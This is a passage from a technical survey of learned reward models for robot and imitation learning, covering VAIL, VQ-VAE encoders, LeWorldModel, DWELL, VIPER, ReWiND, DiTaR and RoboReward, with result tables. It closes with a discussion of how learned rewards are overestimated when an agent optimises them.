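Peng and colleagues set I_c = 0.5 and α = 10⁻⁵ for imitating motions. If the KL divergence stays at 2.5, β rises by 0.00002 per update, or by 0.2 over 10,000 updates. Once the divergence drops below 0.5, β falls. The user chooses how much information to allow instead of choosing the penalty, which adapts as the agent becomes more like the expert.

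The limit rules out a perfect discriminator, because telling two equally common classes apart without error takes one bit, or 0.69 nats. Suppose the encoder uses one dimension and gives all expert observations one mean and all agent observations the opposite mean. With a limit of 0.5 nats, the best means are 0.80 and −0.80 with a noise variance of 0.37, and the discriminator classifies about 90% of the noisy samples correctly. With a limit of 0.1 nats, it classifies 68% correctly.

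The bottleneck's prior removes features that help too little in telling expert from agent, while an ordinary VAE's prior removes features that change too few pixels. A four-pixel lamp can therefore survive the bottleneck if the expert reacts to it and the agent doesn't. But once the agent has learned to react to the lamp, the lamp no longer separates the two, and nothing in the training objective favors keeping it.

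In the main experiments, a simulated humanoid had to copy a single motion-capture recording. The table shows the average error of the joint angles in radians, over three runs per learned reward. GAIL is the same method without a bottleneck, and VAIL is the version with one:

| Skill | GAIL | GAIL with noise in its last hidden layer | VAIL | Hand-designed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
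| Cartwheel | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Dance | 1.31 | 1.14 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Run | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Spin kick | 1.07 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The column with added noise shows why the prior matters. Without a KL penalty, the network can make its latents so large that the noise becomes negligible. The penalty prevents this, and the error falls much further than with noise alone on every skill except running.

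Peng and colleagues also compared fixed values of β with the adaptive multiplier. When β was too small, the agent did no better than with GAIL. Large values sped up early learning but led to a worse final result, and the adaptive version performed best overall. One would expect this pattern if a prior that is too weak or too strong harms the reward, but the test measured the agent's imitation, not the reward itself.

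The motion-capture experiments used body positions as input. One further test used a 64 × 64 colour video of a running character as the demonstration. VAIL learned to run from it, while GAIL and a reward based on pixel error both failed. The scene was synthetic, so this result doesn't show whether VAIL would work on cluttered real recordings.

### Does the constrained reward transfer?

A GAIL discriminator usually can't train a new agent from scratch, so Peng and colleagues tested transfer with a related method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). Its discriminator contains the function

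f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Like Φ in the earlier discussion of ambiguous rewards, h doesn't affect which policy is best, so only g needs to be saved as the reward. VAIRL, the version with a bottleneck, puts separate encoders in front of g and h.

Each method learned a reward from an expert in a maze, and a new policy then trained on that reward in a mirror image of the maze. The C-maze has one internal wall and the S-maze has two. The average true returns over five runs, with standard deviations, were:

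| Reward learned by | C-maze, mirrored | S-maze, mirrored |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −15.3 ± 7.8 | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
| AIRL with gradient penalty | −9.1 ± 0.4 | −0.1 ± 0.3 |
| VAIRL with β = 0 | −25.5 ± 7.2 | 62.3 ± 33.2 |
| VAIRL | −10.0 ± 2.2 | 74.0 ± 38.7 |
| VAIRL with gradient penalty | −9.2 ± 0.4 | 156.5 ± 5.6 |
| Expert | −5.1 | 153.2 |

Comparing VAIRL with its β = 0 version isolates the prior's effect, because both use the same encoders and random sampling. In the C-maze, the prior clearly helps, but a gradient penalty, which keeps the discriminator from becoming too steep, does just as well without it. In the S-maze, the results with and without the prior overlap too much to tell apart with five runs, and most of the improvement over AIRL is already there at β = 0. Using the prior and gradient penalty together reached the expert's level, but the table has no run with the gradient penalty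 and β = 0, so it doesn't show whether the prior was necessary.

Peng and colleagues found that the learned reward in the C-maze was substantially smoother with the bottleneck than without it. The observations in both mazes were two-dimensional positions, which contain no irrelevant details for the bottleneck to remove, so the experiment doesn't test whether the prior helps the reward ignore a changing background.

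### Plain against variational autoencoders

If a prior makes rewards more robust, a VAE should lose less performance than a plain autoencoder when the demonstrations are noisy. *Auto-Encoding Adversarial Imitation Learning* makes this comparison. Its reward for a state and action is 1/(1 + e), where e is the autoencoder's squared reconstruction error. Training lowers e on the expert's data and raises it on the agent's. An error of 0.01 gives a reward of 0.99, and an error of 4 gives 0.2. A small deviation from the expert therefore reduces the reward only slightly, whereas a discriminator can learn to penalize it heavily.

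The test covered six simulated walking, running and swimming tasks, with clean demonstrations and with random noise added to them. In the table, 1 is the expert's level. The paper reports the VAE only as a percentage improvement over the best alternative reward, so its scores here follow from those percentages:

| Reward | Clean demonstrations | Noisy demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Best alternative | 0.83 | 0.54 |
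| Plain autoencoder | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| VAE | about 0.89 | about 0.77 |

The plain autoencoder scored slightly higher in both cases. Noise lowered its score by 12% and the VAE's by 14%, so the prior did not visibly improve robustness. The percentages come without a spread between runs, and differences this small could be chance. Using reconstruction error as the reward helped in both versions.

These inputs were state vectors, and the reward didn't take the latents as input. The prior could affect the reward only by limiting how well the autoencoder reconstructs its inputs, so the result doesn't show whether a VAE or a plain autoencoder gives better latents for a separate reward function.

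### Gaussian and discrete latents

A vector-quantised VAE, or VQ-VAE, replaces the Gaussian prior with a prior over a short list of learned vectors, called the codebook. The encoder divides the image into a grid and outputs one vector per cell, and the algorithm replaces each vector with the nearest codebook entry. If the codebook has four entries and the prior treats them as equally likely, the KL term is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats per cell for every image. Because this term is constant, it doesn't affect training, and leaving a ball out of the latents no longer lowers the penalty. The sizes of the grid and the codebook instead limit how much information the latents can carry.

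Maathuis (2020), in *On the Scalability of Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning in High-Dimensional State Spaces*, a master's thesis at the University of Groningen, tested this on three video games. He trained AIRL on 20 expert demonstrations per game and gave its reward model raw images, the latents of a plain autoencoder, those of a VAE, or the codes of a VQ-VAE. The policy itself always received images. The results, read partly from learning curves, were:

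| Game | Raw images | Plain autoencoder | VAE | VQ-VAE | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catcher | best score | catches most balls | catches most balls | catches most balls | over 100 |
| Pong | learns nothing | learns nothing | learns nothing | learns nothing | 21 |
| Freeway | at most 9 | below raw images | similar to raw images | about 21 | 32.6 |

In Freeway, the player scores a point for each crossing of a busy road. The reward based on the VQ-VAE led to more than double the score of the reward learned from raw images, but the agent moved forward as fast as possible and never learned to avoid the cars. A reward for moving up the screen would explain this behaviour, so the score isn't evidence that the reward used the information about cars in the latent code.

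The Pong results show that a good encoder isn't enough to learn a useful reward. The VQ-VAE reconstructed the images almost perfectly, including the ball, while the plain autoencoder and the VAE lost small details. But the agent learned nothing from the reward with any of the encoders.

The thesis doesn't isolate the effect of discrete latents. The VQ-VAE encodes an image as 800 bits in a 20 × 20 grid, with each cell corresponding to 4 × 4 pixels, whereas the other encoders end in a layer with 80 outputs for the whole image. The grid gives a small object its own cells, which could help even with continuous values. DreamerV2 also uses discrete latents, but it receives its rewards from the environment. Separating the effect of the prior's form from that of the latents' capacity would require comparing Gaussian and discrete grids that hold the same amount of information.

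### LeWorldModel: a Gaussian without a decoder

REED's distillation version could collapse to a single latent. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, prevent this by requiring the latents to look like draws from a standard normal distribution. Their model has an encoder and a predictor but no decoder, and its loss has two terms:

L = ‖ẑ′ − z′‖² + λ·SIGReg(Z)

Here ẑ′ is the predicted next latent, z′ is the encoded next image, Z is a batch of latents and λ = 0.1 is a weight. SIGReg (Sketched-Isotropic-Gaussian Regularizer) draws 1,024 random directions in latent space, projects the batch onto each one, measures how far the projected values are from a standard normal distribution, and averages the results. If the projections are standard normal in every possible direction, the latents follow an isotropic Gaussian.

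A later method with the same kind of regulariser, DWELL, spells out the measure. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds*, write it for one direction as

T = ∫ e^(−s²) · |φ(s) − e^(−s²/2)|² ds

where e^(−s²/2) belongs to the standard normal distribution and φ(s) is the corresponding function of the projected latents. For latents that lie symmetrically around zero, φ(s) is the average of cos(s·h) over all projected values h. If the encoder maps every image to 0, then φ(s) = 1 everywhere and T ≈ 0.13. If half of the values are −1 and half are 1, as for a lamp that is on in half of the images, T ≈ 0.016. For a perfect match, T is 0.

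Unlike the KL term of a VAE, which applies to each image separately, SIGReg applies only to the batch as a whole. A single image can therefore have a noise-free latent, and SIGReg doesn't penalise storing a feature. The loss also doesn't depend directly on a feature's pixel area. But SIGReg only requires the latents to vary equally in all directions, so the encoder can leave out the ball if other features fill the space. The prediction error favours features that can be predicted from the previous latent and the action, so storing random flicker increases it.

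Equal variance also changes how much each feature contributes to a reward on these latents. In the earlier example of a background and a ball that always changed together, the background contributed 83% of the reward on a linear VAE's latents. If each feature has its own direction with variance 1, a penalty on squared weights makes each contribute half of the reward.

LeWorldModel's own reward is based on the distance to a goal image. A planner chooses actions to minimise ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖², where ẑ_H is the last predicted latent and z_g is the latent of the goal. Because all latent directions vary equally, each contributes the same amount to a typical squared distance. This helps the distance reflect changes to a small cup, but if nine other independent features also vary, each with its own direction, they make up 90% of the squared distance even if they are irrelevant to the task.

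On Push-T, where the agent pushes a block into a target position, Maes and colleagues report that LeWorldModel has an 18% higher success rate than PLDM, the decoder-free planner from the offline navigation tests. LeWorldModel replaces all seven terms of PLDM's collapse-preventing loss at once, so the comparison supports the new objective as a whole but doesn't measure what the Gaussian shape contributes to the reward.

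### Rewards on latents that no image produced

People label real images, so it is natural to fit a reward function to posterior latents. A planner that uses a latent dynamics model then applies that function to prior latents, which the model predicts without an image.

Suppose a robot pushes a block that stays on the table half the time and falls off otherwise. The encoder gives staying a latent of 1 and falling a latent of −1, and their rewards are 1 and 0. A deterministic predictor trained on squared error outputs the average latent, 0, which matches neither outcome. A reward function fitted only to latents near 1 and −1 can give any value at 0. If it trains on the predicted latent instead, it learns the correct average reward, 0.5. A prior that is a distribution, as in the Dreamer agents, can represent both outcomes, but its errors still accumulate over many imagined steps.

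DWELL, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, trains its reward on such predictions. It builds the dynamics model and the policy on one pretrained vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input. The large network stays frozen, and only small added sets of weights learn. Both prior and posterior are single vectors here, not distributions. The reward function R trains as follows:

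1. The algorithm picks a recorded stretch of experience and computes the posterior latent at one step.
2. It draws a random number of steps to look ahead.
3. The predictor computes the later latents from the recorded actions alone, without any images.
4. R predicts the reward from the last of these latents, and the recorded reward for that moment serves as the target.

R therefore trains on inputs that contain the same kind of errors as those it meets in planning. Li and colleagues compared DWELL with LeWorldModel, adapted to the same vision-language policy, and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method without a world model. The success rates over three runs were:

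| Task | LeWorldModel, adapted | GRPO | DWELL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| FrozenLake, reaching a goal among holes | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Navigation through rooms | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Household tasks | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Overall, with object manipulation | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

DWELL's overall rate includes a manipulation score of 0.28, but the four manipulation tasks listed average 0.21. With 0.21, the overall rate would be 0.36, still the highest.

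It is unknown how much of this gain comes from training the reward on predictions, because Li and colleagues did not test a version with a reward fitted on posterior latents. They did remove or change several other parts, and success on Sokoban fell from 0.53 to 0.38 when the policy used a separate latent space. In the household tasks, they trained R on predictions up to 4 steps ahead, but the success reward in imagined sequences came at step 15, so part of the gap remained.

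The environment supplied the rewards in all these tasks. The same procedure could work with human labels, since it needs only a recorded image, the actions that led to it, and a label for the image. When people judge imagined sequences, as in DROPJ, the learned reward is already trained on predicted latents.

### Priors over rewards and over judges

A prior can also apply to the reward itself. *CWAE-IRL* (Kusari, 2019) treats the reward as the latent variable of an autoencoder. The encoder takes a state, an action and the next state, and outputs a distribution over the reward, which is a single number. The decoder tries to reconstruct the next state from the first state, the action and the reward. A penalty pulls the rewards towards a Gaussian prior. Kusari replaced the usual KL divergence with a measure that compares samples from the two distributions, because the KL term gave very large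 values with little data.

The Gaussian prior sets the scale of the reward, which demonstrations alone do not determine. Kusari reports that the method matched the true scale better than three older methods in a 10 × 10 grid world. On a pendulum, the average error of the predicted reward stayed near zero, though large positive and negative errors can also average to zero.

It is unclear why this latent should be a reward. Any number that helps predict the next state can improve the objective, whether or not the expert wanted that state. If the state and action fully determine the next state, the latent isn't needed and can be pure noise. The objective also can't distinguish a reward from its negative, because the Gaussian prior is symmetric around zero and the decoder can reverse the sign. Kusari's tests did not include images or vary the prior.

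A prior over judges helps when people disagree. If half of the users want a robot to drive fast and half want it to drive slowly, a single reward fitted to all their comparisons treats both speeds as equally good. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) gives each user a latent u instead. An encoder infers u from the user's own comparisons, and the reward function takes both the situation and u as input. Training maximises

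E[log P(A ≻ B | u)] − β·KL(q(u | comparisons) ‖ p(u))

where P(A ≻ B | u) is the Bradley–Terry probability under that user's reward and p(u) is a standard normal distribution. The experiments covered three simulated robotics environments and two language tasks. Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, the scale of the learned reward can vary greatly between users, which makes it harder to train one policy for all of them.

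This latent can collapse just as a VAE's latents do. Suppose 90% of users prefer A in every pair and 10% prefer B. A single reward then has an average loss of 0.325 nats per comparison. Storing each user's group in u reduces this loss by at most 0.325 nats but adds a penalty of at least 0.325·β. When β is 1 or more, ignoring the minority therefore gives a total loss no higher than representing it.

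Kim and Kim (2026) observed such a collapse in language models in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They checked for it by reversing all of a user's answers and encoding them again. The mean of u changed sign in a working encoder but stayed the same in a collapsed one. Users with different tastes formed separate groups in the latent space on a simple dataset about pets, but they merged on a more complex dataset with two or four types of preference. Kim and Kim attribute the collapse to noisy answers and a reward model that can fit the comparisons from the text alone. They reduced it by training the encoder to give users with opposite answers opposite means. Their experiments used only text, so they don't show how often user latents collapse when people judge images.

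## What have large pretrained video models changed?

RIG trained its VAE on as few as 100 images of a single task. More recent reward models often start from networks pretrained on large, mixed collections of images or video. These collections cover many more objects, rooms and camera angles than one robot could record, so the network's latents are arbitrary in fewer situations.

Reward-learning methods adopted large pretrained models gradually. VIPER (2023) and Diffusion Reward (2023) trained video models from scratch on expert recordings of the benchmark tasks themselves. ReWiND (2025) added a frozen image encoder and about 356,000 robot recordings from other laboratories, and DiTaR (2026) builds on the frozen VAE of a large video generator. These methods also differ in how they turn a pretrained network into a reward.

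### Likelihood under a video model

A model that has learned to predict expert videos gives a high probability to frames that an expert would produce. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, use this probability as the reward. Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

1. A discrete autoencoder similar to a VQ-VAE turns each 64 × 64 image into a grid of 8 × 8 or 16 × 16 codes.
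2. A transformer learns from expert videos to predict the codes of the next frame from those of earlier frames.
3. The agent acts, and each step earns the reward

r = ln p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ₋ₖ, …, xₜ) + β·r_expl

where k sets how many earlier frames the model sees and r_expl is a bonus for exploring. The model needs no actions, and it stays fixed while the agent learns, unlike a discriminator. VIPER came close to expert level on 15 simulated control tasks and did better than an adversarial method.

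The reward includes an exploration bonus because the most probable behaviour can differ from the expert's. Suppose the expert turns left at 60% of junctions and right at 40%. An agent that copies these proportions gets an average likelihood reward of −0.67 per junction, but one that always turns left gets ln 0.6 = −0.51. If the bonus equals the entropy of the agent's own choices, the copying agent scores −0.67 + 0.67 = 0, while the one that always turns left still scores −0.51. In practice, the bonus only approximates this entropy, but the agent's behaviour collapsed without the bonus.

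A likelihood also depends on everything in the picture. In Pong, the expert's opponent never scored, so the reward became noisy as soon as the agent's opponent scored, and hiding the scoreboard made the policies more stable. On some robot tasks, neighbouring frames were so similar that standing still had a high likelihood, and the robot rarely moved until Escontrela and colleagues trained the model on every fourth frame. They also report that a model with a small code grid can lose the ball in Breakout, so small objects can still disappear, as they did with the simple VAE.

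Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, found that VIPER gave much lower rewards to expert videos it hadn't trained on, although the behaviour was just as good. Their reward doesn't score the next frame. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, predicts the next frame from the last two, and the reward measures how certain that prediction is:

r_ce = −H(p(· | z_c)) = E[log p(z | z_c)]

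Here z_c stands for the codes of the last two frames, H is the entropy, and the expectation is over frames z that the model generates. The generated frames resembled each other more closely after expert frames, with an average perceptual distance of 0.017, than after random behaviour, where the distance was 0.060.

This reward does not depend on whether the next frame matches the prediction, so a mistake lowers it only after appearing in the frames the model conditions on. The reward also penalizes all uncertainty. If experts grasp a handle from the left as often as from the right, the entropy just before the grasp is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The agent therefore gets a lower reward there than where only one continuation is possible, even though it has done nothing wrong.

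The full reward is (1 − α)·r_ce + α·r_expl + r_task, with r_ce rescaled to the expert videos. The environment supplies r_task, which is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and Huang and colleagues consider it crucial for complex tasks. On all but one task, α was 0.95, so r_ce had a weight of only 0.05. Diffusion Reward improved on the best alternative by 38% on seven tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm, and by 35% on three tasks with a simulated hand. The alternatives also received the success reward.

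### Predicted progress

Expert behaviour looks typical at every stage of a task, so a likelihood doesn't show how much of the task is done. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, train a network to predict this directly. For frame t of a successful recording with T frames, the target is t/T. The loss for a recording is

Σₜ (R(x₁…xₜ, ℓ) − t/T)² + Σₜ R(x′₁…x′ₜ, ℓ)²

where ℓ is the written instruction and x′ is a video of some other task, for which progress should be 0. DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on a large image collection, and a small text encoder both stay frozen. Only a small transformer on top of them learns.

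Successful recordings contain no failures, so ReWiND creates examples of failure by playing part of a video backwards. Suppose a robot grasps a cup at frame 60 of 100. If the video then runs backwards for 20 frames, the robot seems to drop the cup, and the target reward falls from 0.6 to 0.4. On unseen MetaWorld tasks, the rank correlation between rewards and the true order of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts was 0.82 with this technique and 0.56 without it.

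Five demonstrations per task from the robot's own surroundings helped more with this ranking than the large robot dataset did. The correlation was still 0.76 without the large dataset but fell to 0.18 without the local demonstrations. The large dataset mattered more for following progress in successful videos of unseen tasks, where removing it lowered the correlation from 0.79 to 0.64.

On a real two-armed robot, one hour of reinforcement learning with ReWiND raised the average success rate on five tasks from 12% to 68%. A person watched the robot and signalled when it succeeded, which gave it a bonus reward and ended the attempt. Zhang and colleagues could not replace this signal with a threshold on predicted progress, because the range of the rewards varied between unseen tasks.

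The target t/T equates progress with elapsed time. If the expert waits 30 frames for a kettle to boil in a 100-frame recording, the target rises by 0.3 while nothing visible changes. Rewinding only produces failures that go back through the expert's own frames, so the training data still lacks failures such as a broken cup. ReWiND's reward also failed to follow the progress in a successful recording of two arms scrubbing a plate, probably because the large dataset contained no two-armed robots and the sponge was partly hidden.

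### Distance to a goal in feature space

RIG's approach also works with pretrained features. V-JEPA 2 learned from video by predicting the features of missing parts of a clip, without a pixel decoder. For robot planning, a second network predicts how these features change with the robot's actions, and the planner looks for the actions that maximise

r = −‖ẑ − z_g‖₁

where ẑ contains the predicted features, z_g those of the goal image, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences. Nothing about this reward has to be learned for a new task, but it has the same limits as any goal image. Goal images can also be hard to obtain outside a simulator, as Huang and colleagues note.

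Text can replace the goal image if images and sentences share a feature space. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, has one. Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *VLM-RM*, used the cosine similarity between the current image and a sentence as the reward:

r = cos(e_image(x), e_text(ℓ))

With prompts such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", a simulated humanoid learned to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position. It didn't learn to stand competently on one leg or with crossed arms. It learned to kneel only with the largest CLIP model tested. All of these tasks are poses, which a single image can show, rather than movements.

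### DiTaR: separating the task from the scene

Pretrained features encode the light and the camera angle as well as the cup. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) proposes DiTaR, a method that separates task-relevant information from the rest using only videos and written instructions.

DiTaR uses the VAE from Wan 2.2, a large video generator, without training it further. This VAE turns a clip of five frames into two latents, V₀ for the start of the clip and V₁ for the rest. Each latent consists of 256 vectors of 48 numbers, or 12,288 numbers, whereas the VAE latent in DROPJ had 32 numbers. A latent this large needs to discard much less of the image. DiTaR then compresses the VAE's output to 128 numbers, so only information that passes through this second, much tighter bottleneck can affect the reward.

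Training has three stages:

1. An encoder computes a latent z_irr from the clip and the instruction ℓ, and a decoder reconstructs the later frames as V₀ + D(V₀, z_irr, ℓ). The decoder already receives the instruction, and a KL term limits what z_irr can hold, so repeating the instruction's content in z_irr would waste space.
2. The encoder and decoder from stage 1 are now frozen, and the decoder no longer receives the instruction. A new encoder computes a latent z_rel from the clip and z_irr, and z_rel takes the instruction's place: V₀ + D(V₀, z_irr, z_rel). Only this new encoder learns, and it can lower the error by recovering from the video what the instruction used to supply.
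3. A flow model learns how z_rel normally develops. Training mixes z_rel with random noise, and the model has to recover the original from the mixture, the five frames before the clip and the instruction.

For example, suppose the instruction is "put the cup on the plate". In stage 1, the decoder can use the instruction to predict that the cup will probably move towards the plate, but not that the camera will shake or a shadow will pass, so z_irr has to supply that information. In stage 2, the decoder no longer has the information about the cup, so z_rel has to provide it.

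Li and colleagues call z_irr task-irrelevant and z_rel task-relevant, but the objective doesn't guarantee this division. The instruction is the same for the whole video, so if z_rel contained only the instruction's content, it would never change and couldn't show how the task was going. It must also contain details such as the cup's movement so far. But information about that movement also helps the decoder in stage 1, and the instruction doesn't specify the movement exactly, so z_irr may already contain some of this information. Only experiments can show how such details are divided between the two latents.

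To compute a reward, DiTaR adds noise to the current z_rel, lets the flow model recover it, and takes the mean squared error e. A small error means that the movement is typical for this instruction and history. The error becomes a compatibility score between 0 and 1, and the reward is the change in this score over four steps:

φₜ = exp(−eₜ)

rₜ = φₜ − φₜ₋₄

If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the score rises from 0.61 to 0.82 and the reward is 0.21. If the error then stays at 0.2, the reward is 0.

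Because the reward is a difference between scores, the robot can't collect it indefinitely by resting in a typical pose. When the rewards are summed over an episode, most of the scores cancel, leaving the sum of the last four minus the sum of the first four, which is at most 4 however long the episode lasts. The difference closely resembles the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which can be added to a reward without changing which policy is best. DiTaR's reward can therefore guide the robot during a task, but it relies on another reward to define success. In simulation, the environment's success reward does this, and DiTaR's policies also receive an exploration bonus.

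When the reward was φₜ itself instead of its change, policies learned more slowly on several tasks, though not on turning a dial. Removing the earlier frames from the flow model's input hurt learning more on some tasks, and a policy for pulling a handle made almost no progress without them.

### How much of DiTaR's gain comes from its latents?

Li and colleagues compared rewards on 12 MetaWorld tasks, four tasks from ManiSkill, another simulated benchmark, and three tasks on a real robot arm. All simulated policies used the same learning algorithm and exploration bonus. The time to 80% success is a fraction of the training budget, and it counts as 1 when a policy never gets there:

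| Learned reward | MetaWorld, final success | MetaWorld, time to 80% | ManiSkill, final success | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (environment reward only) | 56.8% | 0.68 | 74.6% | – |
| VIPER | 39.9% | 0.73 | 40.9% | 16.7% |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1% | 0.92 | 30.8% | 26.7% |
| ReWiND | 65.2% | 0.61 | 55.0% | 43.3% |
| DiTaR without its task-relevant latent | 67.2% | 0.46 | – | – |
| DiTaR | 94.3% | 0.24 | 87.5% | 83.3% |

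The ablation without the task-relevant latent is the best evidence for DiTaR's central idea. It compresses the same frozen VAE's output with an encoder trained in one stage, on reconstruction alone and without language. The flow model is retrained the same way, and the reward formula and policy training don't change. Success falls by 27 percentage points, to about the level of ReWiND. So even with a large pretrained VAE, reconstruction alone didn't produce the latents that the reward needed.

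The comparison with the other methods is less clear, because DiTaR learned from different data. VIPER, Diffusion Reward and ReWiND learned from expert videos of the benchmark tasks. DiTaR's training data was 95% real robot recordings, from three large datasets, and 5% videos from the two benchmarks. ReWiND was also trained without the large robot dataset it normally uses. Part of DiTaR's lead may therefore come from broader data.

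Diffusion Reward was the best method in its developers' tests but the worst here, where it did far worse than using no learned reward. The two studies used different tasks and different versions of MetaWorld. Both usually gave the learned reward a small weight. On ten of the 12 MetaWorld tasks, the learned reward had a weight of 0.05 and the exploration bonus had a weight of 0.95. Every learned reward used the same weights, which may suit some rewards better than others.

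In the real-robot test, Li and colleagues used each reward model to score 150 demonstrations, then trained policies on the scored recordings without any practice on the robot. DiTaR's policies succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts, compared with 13 for ReWiND, a gap too large to be explained by chance variation between attempts. But the test didn't include a policy that only copies the demonstrations, so it doesn't show how much any of the rewards improved on imitation.

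To test whether DiTaR ignores the scene, they altered expert videos without changing the robot's behaviour and measured how far each reward moved:

| Videos | Change | DiTaR | ReWiND | VIPER | Diffusion Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld | camera moved | 24.3% | 59.5% | 44.6% | 42.8% |
| MetaWorld | camera turned by 8° | 28.3% | 55.0% | 40.9% | 44.7% |
| MetaWorld | strong change in lighting | 19.4% | 30.1% | 49.7% | 39.3% |
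| Real robot | camera moved | 4.2% | 60.8% | 10.2% | 32.3% |
| Real robot | camera turned by 8° | 4.3% | 30.0% | 16.1% | 34.7% |
| Real robot | strong change in lighting | 1.6% | 10.2% | 29.5% | 21.0% |

DiTaR's reward changed least in every row, but changing the camera on MetaWorld still shifted it by about a quarter. The shifts were smaller on real videos, perhaps because DiTaR was trained mostly on data from real robots filmed from various angles.

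Percentages also make it hard to compare different kinds of reward. If VIPER's log-likelihood falls from −2 to −3, it changes by 50%. Subtracting 8 from every reward makes the same fall one from −10 to −11, a change of 10%, even though both versions favour the same policies in episodes of fixed length.

The direction of a change doesn't have this problem. When Li and colleagues duplicated frames in real robot videos to make the robot appear to stop, DiTaR's reward fell by 26.4% while VIPER's rose by 5.3%. VIPER's tendency to reward standing still appeared again three years later, in another group's test.

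### General robot reward models

DiTaR uses one pretrained model for many tasks, but each simulated task still needs its own success reward. General robot reward models, which are vision-language models that score a video against an instruction, are meant to supply that reward too. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two such models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to rate a whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect).

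Most public robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues created failed examples from them. They changed a video's instruction, so a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short. A language model proposed the new instructions, and a separate check rejected doubtful examples. The final training set had about 45,000 scored examples.

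On 2,831 human-checked test examples, the larger model's average error was 0.67 points, compared with 0.69 for the best general-purpose model, GPT-5 mini from 2025. Without the artificial failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45, although it stayed at about 0.8 on the part of the test that came from a dataset with real failures. A reward model can thus look accurate on the kind of robot whose failures it was trained on and be poor elsewhere. Even the larger model had an error of 1.39 on one two-armed robot.

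Lee and colleagues then used the scores as the only reward for a real robot arm, on two tasks that were not in the training data. The table gives success rates over 20 attempts:

| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
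| A person's judgement | 75% | 90% |

A pretrained reward model can replace the person who signals success, with some loss of performance. The model scores an attempt only once it ends, which suits short tasks like these better than long ones.

Other groups tested such models later in 2026. *Robometer* (2026) presents a competing model that learns from predicted progress and from comparisons between attempts. On unfamiliar data, it ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts with a Kendall correlation of 0.66, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. RoboReward's smaller model reached 0.50 and its larger one 0.47, although the larger one had the lower error on RoboReward's own benchmark. The test favours models with finer scores, because a five-step scale produces many ties, which add nothing to the correlation.

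*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) tested Robometer on about 10,000 recorded attempts from each of four groups of tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. Both Robometer and an untuned vision-language model judged success poorly in the Goal group, where reinforcement learning also improved the policies least.

*RoboValue* (October 2026) is a benchmark that tests reward models, including RoboReward and Robometer, on the same tasks with a different robot or different surroundings. With a new robot, the models largely kept their strengths. But the three that were best at judging outcomes all got worse at tracking progress when this required remembering earlier events. For instance, if a robot has to press two buttons in turn, the image after the second press may not show whether it pressed the first.

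## Does the learned reward hold up when an agent optimises it?

Benchmarks such as RoboValue test reward models on recorded attempts. An agent that trains on the reward produces new attempts, and it favours those that the model scores too highly.

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 familiar plans, each with a true reward of 0.5, and 1,000 plans unlike anything in the training data, each with a true reward of 0. The reward model's errors are normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the familiar plans and 1 for the unfamiliar ones. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.2 on average. The highest predicted reward is therefore about 0.8 among the familiar plans and 3.2 among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner picks an unfamiliar plan, whose true reward is 0. Held-out recordings contain only familiar plans, so the errors measured on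 them still have a standard deviation of 0.1.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found such false peaks in a small simulated world with two rooms. The agent earned reward for staying in the inner room, so the training data contained little from the outer one. The reward networks gave some unfamiliar states very high rewards. When one of these rewards exceeded those of all familiar states, a new policy could maximise the learned reward by going to that unfamiliar state.

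### Where the overestimate comes from

If a learned reward f(e(x)) fails when an agent optimises it, the error can come from the encoder e, the reward function f or, if the agent trains on imagined sequences, the dynamics model.

An encoder causes an overestimate when it gives a bad image the same latent as a good one. Suppose a robot puts cups on a shelf, and the encoder doesn't distinguish sound cups from cracked ones. Half of the labelled images show an empty shelf and have a label of 0. The other half show a cup on the shelf, and 95% of these cups are sound (label 1) and 5% cracked (label 0). The reward function with the smallest squared error gives 0 to an empty shelf and 0.95 to any cup. On held-out images from the same source, its correlation with the labels is 0.95. Now let the robot choose between two ways of working for 100 steps, with one reward for each cup it places:

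| Policy | Cups placed | Sound cups | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 5 | 4.75 | 5 |
| Fast | 10 | 1 | 9.5 | 1 |

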